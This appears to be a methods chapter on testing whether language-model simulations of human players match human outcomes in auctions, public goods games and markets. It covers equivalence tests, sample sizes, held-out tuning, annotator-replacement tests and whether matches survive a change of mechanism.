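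Even a perfect classifier with unlimited records can assess play only in the situations those records contain. To show that the previous section's cooperators are unconditional, an experimenter has to defect against them and see whether they still cooperate.

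## Testing whether outcomes are equivalent

A designer who has compared simulated and human play still has to compare the results, such as the revenue, the winner or the average contribution. Researchers usually use a significance test for this, and they often read "no significant difference" as evidence that the results are the same. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

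Suppose the average contribution in a public goods game varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 tokens. A researcher runs 20 human and 20 simulated groups, which gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of 6.3 tokens. If simulated groups contribute 10 tokens more than human groups, a significance test will miss this about two times in three, so a nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was small. With 5,000 groups of each kind, the same test would usually detect a harmless difference of one token.

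### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the results differ by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. The method comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The most common version is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". If $\mu$ is the true difference and $\Delta$ the margin, the hypotheses are

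$$H_0:\ \mu\le-\Delta\ \text{ or }\ \mu\ge\Delta \qquad\text{versus}\qquad H_1:\ -\Delta<\mu<\Delta.$$

The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Fix $\Delta$ before seeing any results, based on the decision that depends on them.
2. Calculate the observed difference $d$ between the simulated and human averages, and its standard error $SE$.
3. Check that the difference is clearly above the lower limit: $(d+\Delta)/SE$ must be greater than 1.645.
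4. Check that it is clearly below the upper limit: $(d-\Delta)/SE$ must be less than −1.645.
5. Declare equivalence only if both checks succeed.

The value 1.645 gives each check a 5% error rate in large samples, and small samples need a slightly larger value. The overall error rate is also at most 5%, because the true difference can't lie beyond both limits at once. Both checks pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

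Suppose the margin is 5 tokens and simulated groups contribute 1.5 tokens more than human groups:

| Standard error | Lower check | Upper check | 90% interval | Equivalent? | Significantly different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.17 | −1.17 | −3.4 to 6.4 | Not shown | No |
| 2 | 3.25 | −1.75 | −1.8 to 4.8 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 13 | −7 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Yes | Yes |

With a standard error of 3, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence, and the researcher needs more groups. With a standard error of 0.5, the simulation clearly differs from people, but by too little to matter. To a researcher using only a significance test, the first row would have looked better than the last.

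### The group is the unit

Researchers have to compute the standard error from the variation between groups, because members of a group influence one another. If one person in a public goods game stops contributing and the other three follow, their decisions are not independent, so the group counts as one observation.

A researcher who treats members of the same group as independent can find equivalence where the data don't support it. With a standard deviation of 20 tokens between group averages, 89 groups of four in each arm give a standard error of 3, as in the first row of the table. If contributions within a group have a correlation of 0.5, individual contributions have a standard deviation of about 25 tokens. Treating the 356 people in each arm as independent would then give a standard error of 1.9 and an interval from −1.6 to 4.6, and the researcher would declare equivalence. Counting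 each round as a separate observation usually understates the standard error even more. If people switch groups between rounds, influence can spread through the whole session, so the session becomes the unit of analysis.

It helps to define the group's outcome from the start. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses one number per public goods game, the group's earnings scaled from 0 (nobody contributed) to 1 (everyone contributed everything). In the example from the first section, the four players earned 500 tokens in total. They would have earned 400 with no contributions and 600 with full contributions, so the group scores 0.5.

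Computer resampling can also lead researchers to count the wrong unit as the sample size. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, could replace one person in a group that rated films. They resampled the same 100 films 300 times, calculated how well the raters agreed each time, and used the number of resamples as the sample size in TOST. The model passed. But a researcher can add resamples without collecting any more ratings, and the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose.

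### How many groups a test needs

If the true difference is zero, the number of groups needed in each arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_{\beta/2})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between group averages. For a 5% error rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a perfect simulation passes, $z_{\beta/2}$ is 1.282. With $\sigma=20$ and $\Delta=5$, each arm needs about 275 groups, so the human arm needs 1,100 people. At the £2.50 per person that Mutzner and colleagues paid, that is £2,750, before allowing for groups that lose a member. A margin of 2.5 tokens would take four times as many people.

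The test needs more groups when the simulation's outcomes differ slightly from people's than when they match exactly. If the true difference is 1.5 tokens, it is only 3.5 tokens below the 5-token limit, and each arm needs about 404 groups.

Simulated groups are cheaper than human ones, so it makes sense to run more of them. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) gives the cheapest combination of sample sizes when the two arms have different costs. If a human group costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the cheapest design has ten times as many simulated groups as human ones. In the example with no true difference, that means about 151 human groups and 1,510 simulated ones.

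Beyond that, more simulation hardly helps. Even with unlimited simulated groups, the example requires 138 human groups, or about 550 people, because the human average is uncertain. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, express this limit as a precision floor of 1.645 times the standard error of the human result. No independent simulation can pass the equivalence test with a margin below this floor. In an experiment they examine, five people held a discussion in which each knew different facts. A language-model facilitator led groups to bring up 2.9 more facts on average, with a standard error of 0.81. The floor is therefore 1.33 facts, almost half the effect, even though the experiment had 70 groups in each of two conditions, or 700 people.

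Checking a simulation's comparison of two mechanisms takes even more people. Suppose a designer wants to show that the simulation gets the difference between the mechanisms right to within 5 tokens. Even with unlimited simulated groups, the designer needs about 275 human groups under each mechanism, or 2,200 people, because both human averages are uncertain. Comparing the mechanisms directly in an experiment with people takes fewer, about 252 groups under each for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-token difference.

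An equivalence test is therefore worth running only if the designer can reuse the simulation for many later questions, or if someone has already collected enough human data. Reuse requires that simulated and human outcomes also match under rules that the test didn't cover.

### Passing without reacting to the rules

A simulation can pass an equivalence test on the difference between two mechanisms even if it behaves the same under both. Suppose people contribute 2 tokens more under one mechanism than under the other, with a standard error of 1.5. A program that always contributes the same amount gets this difference wrong by 2 tokens. The 90% interval for its error extends to $2+1.645\times1.5\approx4.5$ tokens from zero, so the program passes with a margin of 5.

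Shao and colleagues recommend calculating this figure from the human data before running the simulation. If the figure is below the margin, passing the test shows that the results agree, but not that the simulation responds to the rules as people do. The researcher then needs a separate check, such as whether the simulation moves in the right direction on an outcome where people clearly change.

They applied this check to GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, but a program that always predicted no effect would also have passed on 42 of those. On the 84 effects where that program would have failed, GPT-4 passed 16 times, while a program with GPT-4's random noise and no real response would be expected to pass 1.6 times. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained real information, but far less than you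 would expect from 58 passes.

A newer model had the same problem. In two experiments, Shao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) messages about how many people support action on climate change. The model passed three of four equivalence tests on people's intentions to speak up. People's intentions had barely changed, so a prediction of no effect passed all four. In one experiment, people's beliefs about what others think changed by 0.351 standard deviations, but the model's changed by 0.065.

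### Whole distributions and several outcomes

TOST on averages doesn't help a seller who wants to know how often an auction will bring in less than £80. The simplest solution is to test the share of auctions below £80 directly. If half of the human auctions are below £80 and the margin is five percentage points, the test needs about 860 human auctions for 80% power, even with unlimited simulated ones. With a margin of ten points, it needs about 215.

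Testing whether two whole distributions are equivalent requires a measure of the distance between them and a margin below which they count as equivalent. Common tests, such as the relabelling test that Gao and colleagues used in the 11–20 game, start from the assumption that the two distributions are the same, so failing to find a difference does not show that they are equivalent. An equivalence test has to show that the true distance is below the margin.

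For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the previous section, there is a simple and somewhat cautious method. With $n$ human groups, the observed share of outcomes at or below each value is within $1.36/\sqrt n$ of the true share, for all values at once, with at least 95% confidence. If the simulated arm is large enough to ignore its own sampling error, the simulation passes when

$$D_{\text{observed}}+\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}<\text{margin}.$$

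With 275 human groups, the added term is 0.08. The observed distance is also above zero, even for a perfect copy, because of the noise floor described in the previous section. With a margin of 0.10, the test requires about 480 human groups, or 1,900 people, to give a perfect copy even a 50% chance of passing. Testing two or three features of the distribution that affect the decision is usually better.

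When a designer needs several outcomes to match, such as revenue, efficiency and the share of unsold items, each has to pass its own test. The 5% level needs no correction for multiple tests, because a simulation that is truly outside the margin on even one outcome will pass that outcome's test, and therefore pass overall, at most 5% of the time. But with three independent outcomes and 80% power for each, a perfect simulation passes all three tests only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% in the earlier example takes about 380 groups per arm instead of 275, or somewhat fewer if the outcomes tend to rise and fall together.

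Testing ten outcomes and reporting whichever ones pass raises the risk of a false pass. If the outcomes are independent and the true difference on each is exactly at the limit of its margin, at least one passes 40% of the time. Choosing margins after seeing the results also raises the risk. When Shao and colleagues let the margin for each survey effect depend on the results, the number of effects on which pure noise seemed to beat a prediction of no effect rose from 1.6 to 49.

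### Tuning prompts on the test data

Simulations seldom match people on the first attempt, so researchers adjust the prompt, the temperature or the mix of simulated personalities. If they test the simulation on the same human data they used to adjust it, the test can't show whether the match extends beyond that data.

Suppose a researcher has data from 45 human groups, which gives a standard error of about 3 tokens, and can run unlimited simulated groups. The researcher changes the prompt until the simulated average equals the human one. The 90% interval for the difference is then −4.9 to 4.9, so the simulation passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 tokens. Any model flexible enough to match the human average would pass, including one that otherwise plays nothing like people. Passing also doesn't show that the simulation matches people on outcomes the researcher didn't adjust, or in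 other mechanisms.

Researchers should tune a simulation on some human groups and test it on others, keeping each group entirely in one set. If the simulation is meant for new mechanisms, the test set should also use different mechanisms from the tuning set. *Designing Behavioral Profiles* follows this approach for public goods games that vary in group size, length, returns and whether players can communicate or punish each other. It builds profiles of simulated players from 366 human games and tests the simulation on 250 other games with 40 different designs.

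Tuning can bring real improvements when it uses data separate from the test data. Shao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's predictions for each survey study using only the other studies, and the number of effects that passed rose from 58 to 76 out of 156. But the human groups used for tuning no longer count towards the test's sample size, which makes testing more expensive.

### Replacement tests for annotators

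The most developed tests of whether language models can replace people concern annotators, who label texts, images or recordings for research. Annotation resembles a very simple mechanism in which several people each submit a label and a rule combines the labels.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human annotator in turn. They set one annotator aside and, for each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The hypotheses are

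$$H_0:\ \rho^f\le\rho^h-\varepsilon\qquad\text{versus}\qquad H_1:\ \rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the model and an annotator tie on 70 of 100 items, the model does better on 12 and the annotator does better on 18. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. The model does slightly worse, but it passes the test against the annotator if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, though not if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

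The model passes overall if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several of them. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some prompting method.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score on the test by always giving the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the average. This scoring suits research that needs one good label per item. Applied to simulated bidders, it would favour copies that all bid the average, which can produce the wrong price in a second-price auction.

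Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove the requirement that the same annotators label every item. Their test, published in November 2026, repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, and then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It compares how well the labels agree before and after the swap, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If $R_h$ is the agreement among humans and $R_m$ the agreement after the swap, the model is an acceptable replacement when

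$$R_m-R_h+0.1\,(1-R_h)>0.$$

If human agreement is 0.60, for example, agreement after the swap has to stay above 0.56. The model passes if the condition holds in at least about 95% of the random draws.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods. Some of this increase is probably luck, because the same items were used to choose the method and to test it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 2026 models, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

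In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model than among people alone. This is an advantage for labelling, but for simulated participants it could mean that the model varies too little. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a version of the test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much. Another version tests each group of annotators separately. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in all 13 demographic groups. Omar and colleagues leave to future work a test of whether the model's labels have the same distribution as people's.

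### What changes when participants interact

Both annotator tests replace a label in existing data and recalculate the result. This works because annotators label items independently, so the other labels would have been the same whoever gave the replaced one.

The same method works for a sealed-bid auction, as long as bidders submit one bid each and don't know that a program is taking part. In the auction with Ana, Ben and Cleo, a researcher can replace Ben's bid of £100 with a simulated bid of £145 and recalculate the winner and the price. By repeating this over many recorded auctions, the researcher can estimate how much revenue changes when a program replaces one bidder, then apply TOST to the revenue, treating each auction as one observation.

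The method fails in an ascending clock auction. The human auction ended when Ben dropped out at £100, so if the simulated Ben stays in until £145, the record doesn't show whether Ana would still have been there. In a repeated public goods game, conditional cooperators would give less after seeing a copy contribute nothing in the first round, but their recorded contributions come from a game in which this never happened. To find out what people would do, the researcher has to run new groups that include both people and copies.

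The annotator tests also replace only one person at a time, so they provide little evidence about full replacement. Suppose each copy contributes 12 more tokens than the person it replaces would, and nobody reacts to anyone else. One copy in a group of four raises the group's average by 3 tokens, which is within a margin of 5, but four copies raise it by 12. If participants react to each other, the error could be larger or smaller than 12, so a test of full replacement has to compare complete simulated groups with complete human ones.

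## Checking that the match survives a change of rules

An equivalence test covers only the mechanism the researcher tested. Most designers want to simulate mechanisms that people have not played yet, since they already have human results for the others. Whether a match carries over to a new mechanism depends on why the outcomes matched, and outcomes can match even when the simulated participants behave nothing like people.

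### Random traders in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices whenever they like, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. In laboratory versions, each buyer privately knows what a unit is worth to them, and each seller knows what it costs. Prices usually settle near the equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. Economists judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible total.

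Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that submit random prices. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve traders, mostly MBA students, traded in a market with an equilibrium price between $82 and $86, and their prices quickly settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote trading programs and asked their teacher for one to compete against. His strategy took one line of code. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their value. The program had no memory and did not learn or try to make a large profit. Twelve copies of it were about 99% efficient, the same as the students, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking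 for a bug that would explain the result.

The program did follow one sensible rule, which was never to offer a trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder also ran random traders without this rule. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the efficiencies, in percent, for their five markets:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |
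| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Random, no rule | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |

With the rule, the efficiency of random traders was within one percentage point of people's in four markets and higher than people's in the fifth. Without the rule, the random traders' efficiency fell in every market, but it fell sharply in only one.

Suppose three buyers value a unit at £100, £90 and £40, and three sellers have costs of £20, £30 and £80. The largest possible gain is £140, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If bids and asks are random and unrestricted, bids keep matching or exceeding asks, so all six people eventually trade and the total gain is only £100, or 71% of the maximum. The no-loss rule prevents the £40 buyer from trading with the £80 seller. This buyer could still buy from the £20 seller, but that is unlikely. If the highest possible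 ask is £200, a random bid from the £100 buyer matches or exceeds a random ask from the £20 seller 18% of the time, while a bid from the £40 buyer does so less than 3% of the time. Units therefore tend to go to the buyers who value them most, even though everyone bids and asks at random.

A designer who cared only about this auction's efficiency could use random traders, which would probably pass an equivalence test with any reasonable margin. But passing would be almost no evidence that random traders behave like people.

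### What the random traders get wrong

In these markets, random traders match people much less closely on price than on efficiency. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat report that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that learned from past bids and asks which offers were likely to succeed.

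Gode and Sunder reported that random traders' prices converge towards equilibrium within each period. This happens because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early, which leaves a narrower range of possible prices for everyone else. But the next period starts with the full range again, so prices don't get closer to equilibrium from one period to the next. Gjerstad and Shachat object to calling this convergence, since prices could swing widely throughout a period and still count as converging if the last trade was near equilibrium.

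Even the average price can be wrong. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that it can differ considerably from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and argued that Gode and Sunder's result depended on the markets they had chosen. Othman (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, agreed that average prices can miss equilibrium but found an error in how Cliff and Bruten calculated them. In a large market that restarts after every trade, Othman found that the share of trades at or below a price $p$ is

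$$F_T(p)=\frac{F_A(p)}{F_A(p)+1-F_B(p)},$$

where $F_A(p)$ and $F_B(p)$ are the shares of asks and bids at or below $p$. Othman arrived at the formula by examining millions of simulated trades, but there is a simple reason for it: the next trade happens at or below $p$ exactly when an ask at or below $p$ arrives before a bid above $p$.

The formula shows how far random traders' average price can be from the competitive price. Suppose there are equal numbers of buyers and sellers, every seller's cost is £50, half of the buyers value a unit at £100, and the other half value it at £40. Only half of the sellers can find a buyer, so competition should push the price down to £50. Random sellers don't compete, and their asks are spread evenly between £50 and £200. Othman's formula gives an average price of about £72.60.

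People don't always reach equilibrium in such markets either. In an experiment Vernon Smith published in 1962, all sellers had the same cost, and the price stayed above equilibrium but became fairly stable. Cliff and Bruten got much closer to human prices by letting their programs raise or lower their profit margins in response to recent offers and trades. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), these programs behave much like people even when all sellers have the same cost or all buyers the same value.

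*A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites a later analysis of the dispute that sides with Gode and Sunder. The two findings are compatible, because prices can move towards equilibrium during a period while their average is still far from it. For a designer, random traders are adequate for predicting efficiency but not for predicting what a seller will earn.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its rules and not from the traders. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that refusing to trade at a loss is a feature of the traders. No exchange could enforce it, because the exchange doesn't know what a unit is worth to each buyer. To reproduce the efficiency of this auction, simulated traders therefore have to match people in one respect, which is refusing to trade at a loss. What they have to match can change with the details of the auction.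 *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that when traders can't keep drawing new random prices, avoiding losses is no longer enough for high efficiency. Learning then raises efficiency sharply, although it slightly lowers efficiency in the original version.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for predicting the effects of new policies from patterns in past data. Those patterns reflected how people had responded to the old policies, and people might behave differently under new ones. Similarly, simulated participants that match people's behaviour under one set of rules may not match it when the rules change.

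Suppose three people with values spread evenly between £0 and £48 bid in first-price auctions, and each bids two thirds of their value, as theory recommends. Simulated participants that always bid two thirds of their value reproduce every bid, and the seller earns £24 on average with either group. The seller then considers a second-price auction. People who understand the new rule bid their full value, so the seller still earns £24 on average. The simulated participants still bid two thirds, which brings in only £16, so the seller wrongly concludes that the switch would cost a third of the revenue.

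Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the rules change, such as what people want and what they know, and to work out their behaviour from that. This is hard because people often don't do what is best for them. Unlike a fixed pattern, a language model can read the new rules, but it may not respond to them much. GPT-4o, for example, bid almost the same share of its value in first-price and second-price auctions.

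### Cooperation when the neighbours change

The networked prisoner's dilemma from the first section includes a change of rules. About 600 people played on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, and about 600 more played on an uneven network where each player had between 2 and 16. In a separate condition, the experimenters reshuffled the connections every round so that players could not build a relationship with the same neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran all of these conditions with Llama 4, which they had chosen from nine models for its match to people on the fixed grid. The table shows how often players cooperated.

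| | Fixed neighbours | New neighbours each round | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, people | 36.8% | 29.2% | −7.6 |
| Grid, Llama 4 | 29.1% | 23.8% | −5.3 |
| Uneven network, people | 40.5% | 32.2% | −8.3 |
| Uneven network, Llama 4 | 31.4% | 36.1% | +4.7 |

People cooperated less with changing neighbours on both networks. Llama 4 also cooperated less on the grid, but more on the uneven network. Its cooperation level was closest to the human one on the uneven network with changing neighbours, where the gap was about four points. Someone who compared only levels would therefore have seen the best match where changing neighbours moved Llama 4's cooperation in the opposite direction from people's.

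How much individuals differed from one another also depended on the condition. On the fixed grid, the standard deviation across individuals was 0.069 for Llama 4 and 0.170 for people. On the fixed uneven network, the two nearly matched, at 0.148 and 0.158. With changing neighbours, Llama 4's standard deviation fell to 0.047 on the grid and 0.089 on the uneven network, while people's rose to 0.209 on both.

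The reason may be that Llama 4 followed a different decision rule. People's chance of cooperating varied roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on whether they had cooperated themselves. Llama 4 often reacted more steeply to its neighbours. On the fixed grid, after it had defected, its chance of cooperating changed in the opposite direction to people's as more neighbours cooperated. After it had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points.

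Some people in the original experiment may have played at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced 20% of the simulated players with ones that chose by coin flip. On the fixed grid, the correlation between the simulated and human cooperation curves rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the correlation between their round-to-round changes from 0.28 to 0.47. The typical error after cooperating fell from 40 points to 26, which is still large. They chose 20% after comparing the results for several shares with the human data, so part of the improvement may not carry over.

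Adding random players did little to bring the distribution of individual cooperation rates closer to that of people. On the fixed grid, the mixed group's average distance from people was 0.081, almost the same as the 0.085 for a group in which everyone cooperated at random at the average human rate. On the fixed uneven network, the purely random group was closer to people than the mixed group was, at 0.074 compared with 0.095. Adding random players therefore made the simulation look more human in some respects, but did not make it respond to neighbours as people do.

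### A rule that helps people and hurts the simulation

A mechanic knows whether a car needs a large repair or a small one, but the customer usually doesn't. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and compares the results with those of a human experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter. Four experts set prices, and each of four customers either chose an expert or received 1.6 points for staying out. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer. A small treatment cost the expert 2 points and a large one 6, but only the large one solved a large problem.

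Without further rules, an expert could provide the small treatment and charge for the large one. Under a rule called verifiability, experts had to charge for the treatment they provided. In theory, this lets customers recognise an honest expert by the prices. An expert who charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one earns 1 point either way, so has no reason to provide the wrong one.

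The table shows the whole market's average income per round, calculated from the reported profits. With reputation, customers could recognise individual experts from earlier rounds. In the last row, the model was prompted to care only about its own payoff.

| | No rule | Verifiability | No rule, reputation | Verifiability, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 16.6 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 14.6 | 8.0 | 20.2 | 15.2 |
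| GPT-5.1, self-interested | 15.2 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 12.6 |

In the market with no rule and no reputation, both versions of GPT-5.1 came within one point of people's income. Adding the verifiability rule raised people's income by 2.3 points and lowered that of GPT-5.1 without a stated goal by 6.6. Efficiency, as Erlei and Meub measure it, rose from 0.13 to 0.34 for people and fell from 0.47 to 0.09 for this version of the model. People became more honest under the rule, giving the small treatment for 53% of large problems instead of 73%, while the simulated experts gave it for almost all large problems with or without the rule. Simulated customers mostly looked for low prices and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave experts, so the rule could not work as the theory describes.

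In the two markets with reputation, the self-interested version did respond to verifiability in the right direction. A researcher who had tested only that pair would have concluded that the simulation reacts properly to the rule.

The close match in the first column is probably partly luck, because human experts received 1.6 points when they stayed out and simulated experts received nothing. The simulated income of 14.6 is also hard to explain, since income should average no more than about 12 points when experts undertreat almost every large problem. But even if it had been 12, verifiability would still have lowered it. Erlei and Meub were studying programs that trade for people and told the model that all the other participants were AI agents, so a prompt written to imitate people could give different results.

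### Do newer models respond to incentives?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where the experimenter can change the stakes and leave everything else the same. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses it all with probability $p$.

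If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 20 when the risk $p$ is below one half. To maximize its expected earnings, a group should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below one half and 20 units each when it is above. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

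Huynh and colleagues ran groups of six copies of the same model at 11 levels of risk. Four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every risk above zero. The table gives the average contribution per player with the usual prompt and with a neutrally worded prompt that told players that only their own final payoff mattered.

| | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% averaged | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% | Goal stated, 90% |
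|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, four models contributed money to prevent a loss even when there was no risk of it. Stating the goal mostly stopped this, except in Grok 4.20. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to a full share at high risk.

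A match at 10% risk alone would have been misleading here too. Groups of Qwen3-235B almost never reached the target, because nearly all of them stopped contributing in the last round. This agrees with the human result at 10% risk, where no group succeeded, but not with the result at 90%.

When Huynh and colleagues asked the models, outside the game, which strategy paid more, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were usually right. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did, so asking a model to explain the incentives is a poor substitute for watching it play. When the models' partners were programs that always contributed a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while the risk explained at most 5%.

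The models are mostly cheaper ones that companies might run in large numbers, each condition had only ten games, and the prompts did not ask for human-like play. A strong dislike of risk could also explain equal contributions at 10% and 90%, though not contributions at 0%. Still, several of the models date from 2026, so the failure to adjust is not limited to older models.

### Holding out whole mechanisms

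A simulation meant for new mechanisms should be tested on mechanisms that weren't used to tune it. The researcher can set aside all the data from one mechanism, choose the model and the prompt using the others, and then simulate the one set aside. Repeating this for each mechanism gives a list of the simulation's errors under unfamiliar rules.

Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues formalised this kind of test in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. Their transfer error is a model's prediction error in one setting after researchers have fitted it to data from others. For a set $T$ of mechanisms used for tuning and a new mechanism $m$, we can write it as

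$$e_T(m),\qquad m\notin T.$$

It helps to compare the transfer error with $e_m(m)$, the error after tuning on the new mechanism itself. If both are large, the simulation can't reproduce behavior under the new mechanism even when tuned on it. If only the transfer error is large, the simulation can fit that behavior but doesn't predict it.

The researcher should also compare the transfer error with that of a very simple prediction, such as that the new rule will change nothing. In the markets with experts and customers, GPT-5.1 without a stated goal was off by 0.3 points in the market with no rule and no reputation, and by 8.5 points after verifiability was introduced. A prediction of no change would have been off by only 2.3 points.

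For this test, the sample size is the number of mechanisms, however many groups played each one. Suppose a researcher fixes the simulation and tests it on $n$ new mechanisms, and the next mechanism comes from the same population. Each of the $n+1$ errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the next one exceeds all the previous ones is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

That figure is 25% with three test mechanisms and falls to 5% with 19. Andrews and colleagues derive intervals with a similar guarantee for models fitted to some settings and then applied to another.

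The "same population" condition is hard to meet. A designer can learn little from nineteen public goods games with different group sizes about what happens once players can punish each other. The held-out mechanisms should differ from the tuning mechanisms in the same way that the future ones will. Choosing the best mechanism by simulation also breaks the condition, because a mechanism is more likely to be chosen if the simulation overestimates its performance. The chosen mechanism may therefore have a larger error than the mechanisms in the test.

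The model that fits best under familiar rules won't necessarily fit best when the rules change. Andrews and colleagues compared economic models with flexible machine-learning methods for predicting the guaranteed amount of money that people value as much as a gamble. The machine-learning methods were more accurate on new data from the same setting, but the economic models were more reliable across settings. Language models differ from both because their training covers many games, perhaps including the one the researcher held out for testing.

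*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory* (2025) takes a first step towards testing whether a match with human play survives a change of rules. It compares Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with people in a large set of two-player games. Llama came close to human levels of cooperation, while Qwen played closer to equilibrium. The study also registers predictions for games outside the original set. Registration prevents later changes to the predictions, but they aren't evidence of transfer until people have played those games.

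### Mechanisms designed on simulated players

The most practical test is to let simulated players choose a mechanism and then run it with people. Raphael Koster and colleagues did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), before language models were common in such work. Their participants received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared investment, and a mechanism divided the proceeds among them.

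The researchers trained neural networks on records of human play to contribute and vote as people did. A second program tested ways of dividing the proceeds on these simulated players and learned which divisions won their votes. The mechanism it learned partly made up for the unequal starting amounts and gave little to players who contributed only a small share of what they had. New groups of people then played under this mechanism and under alternatives designed by humans, and the majority voted for the learned mechanism.

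Koster and colleagues used the same approach in a 2025 study of a common resource. A mechanism hands out money from a shared pool, and each recipient can return some of it with interest or keep it all. If too few people give back, the pool runs out. The program learned a mechanism on simulated players that was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily withheld money from people who had not given back. With human participants, this mechanism produced a larger and more equal surplus than the standard mechanisms tested. The researchers also used it to develop a similar mechanism that was easier to explain, which players preferred.

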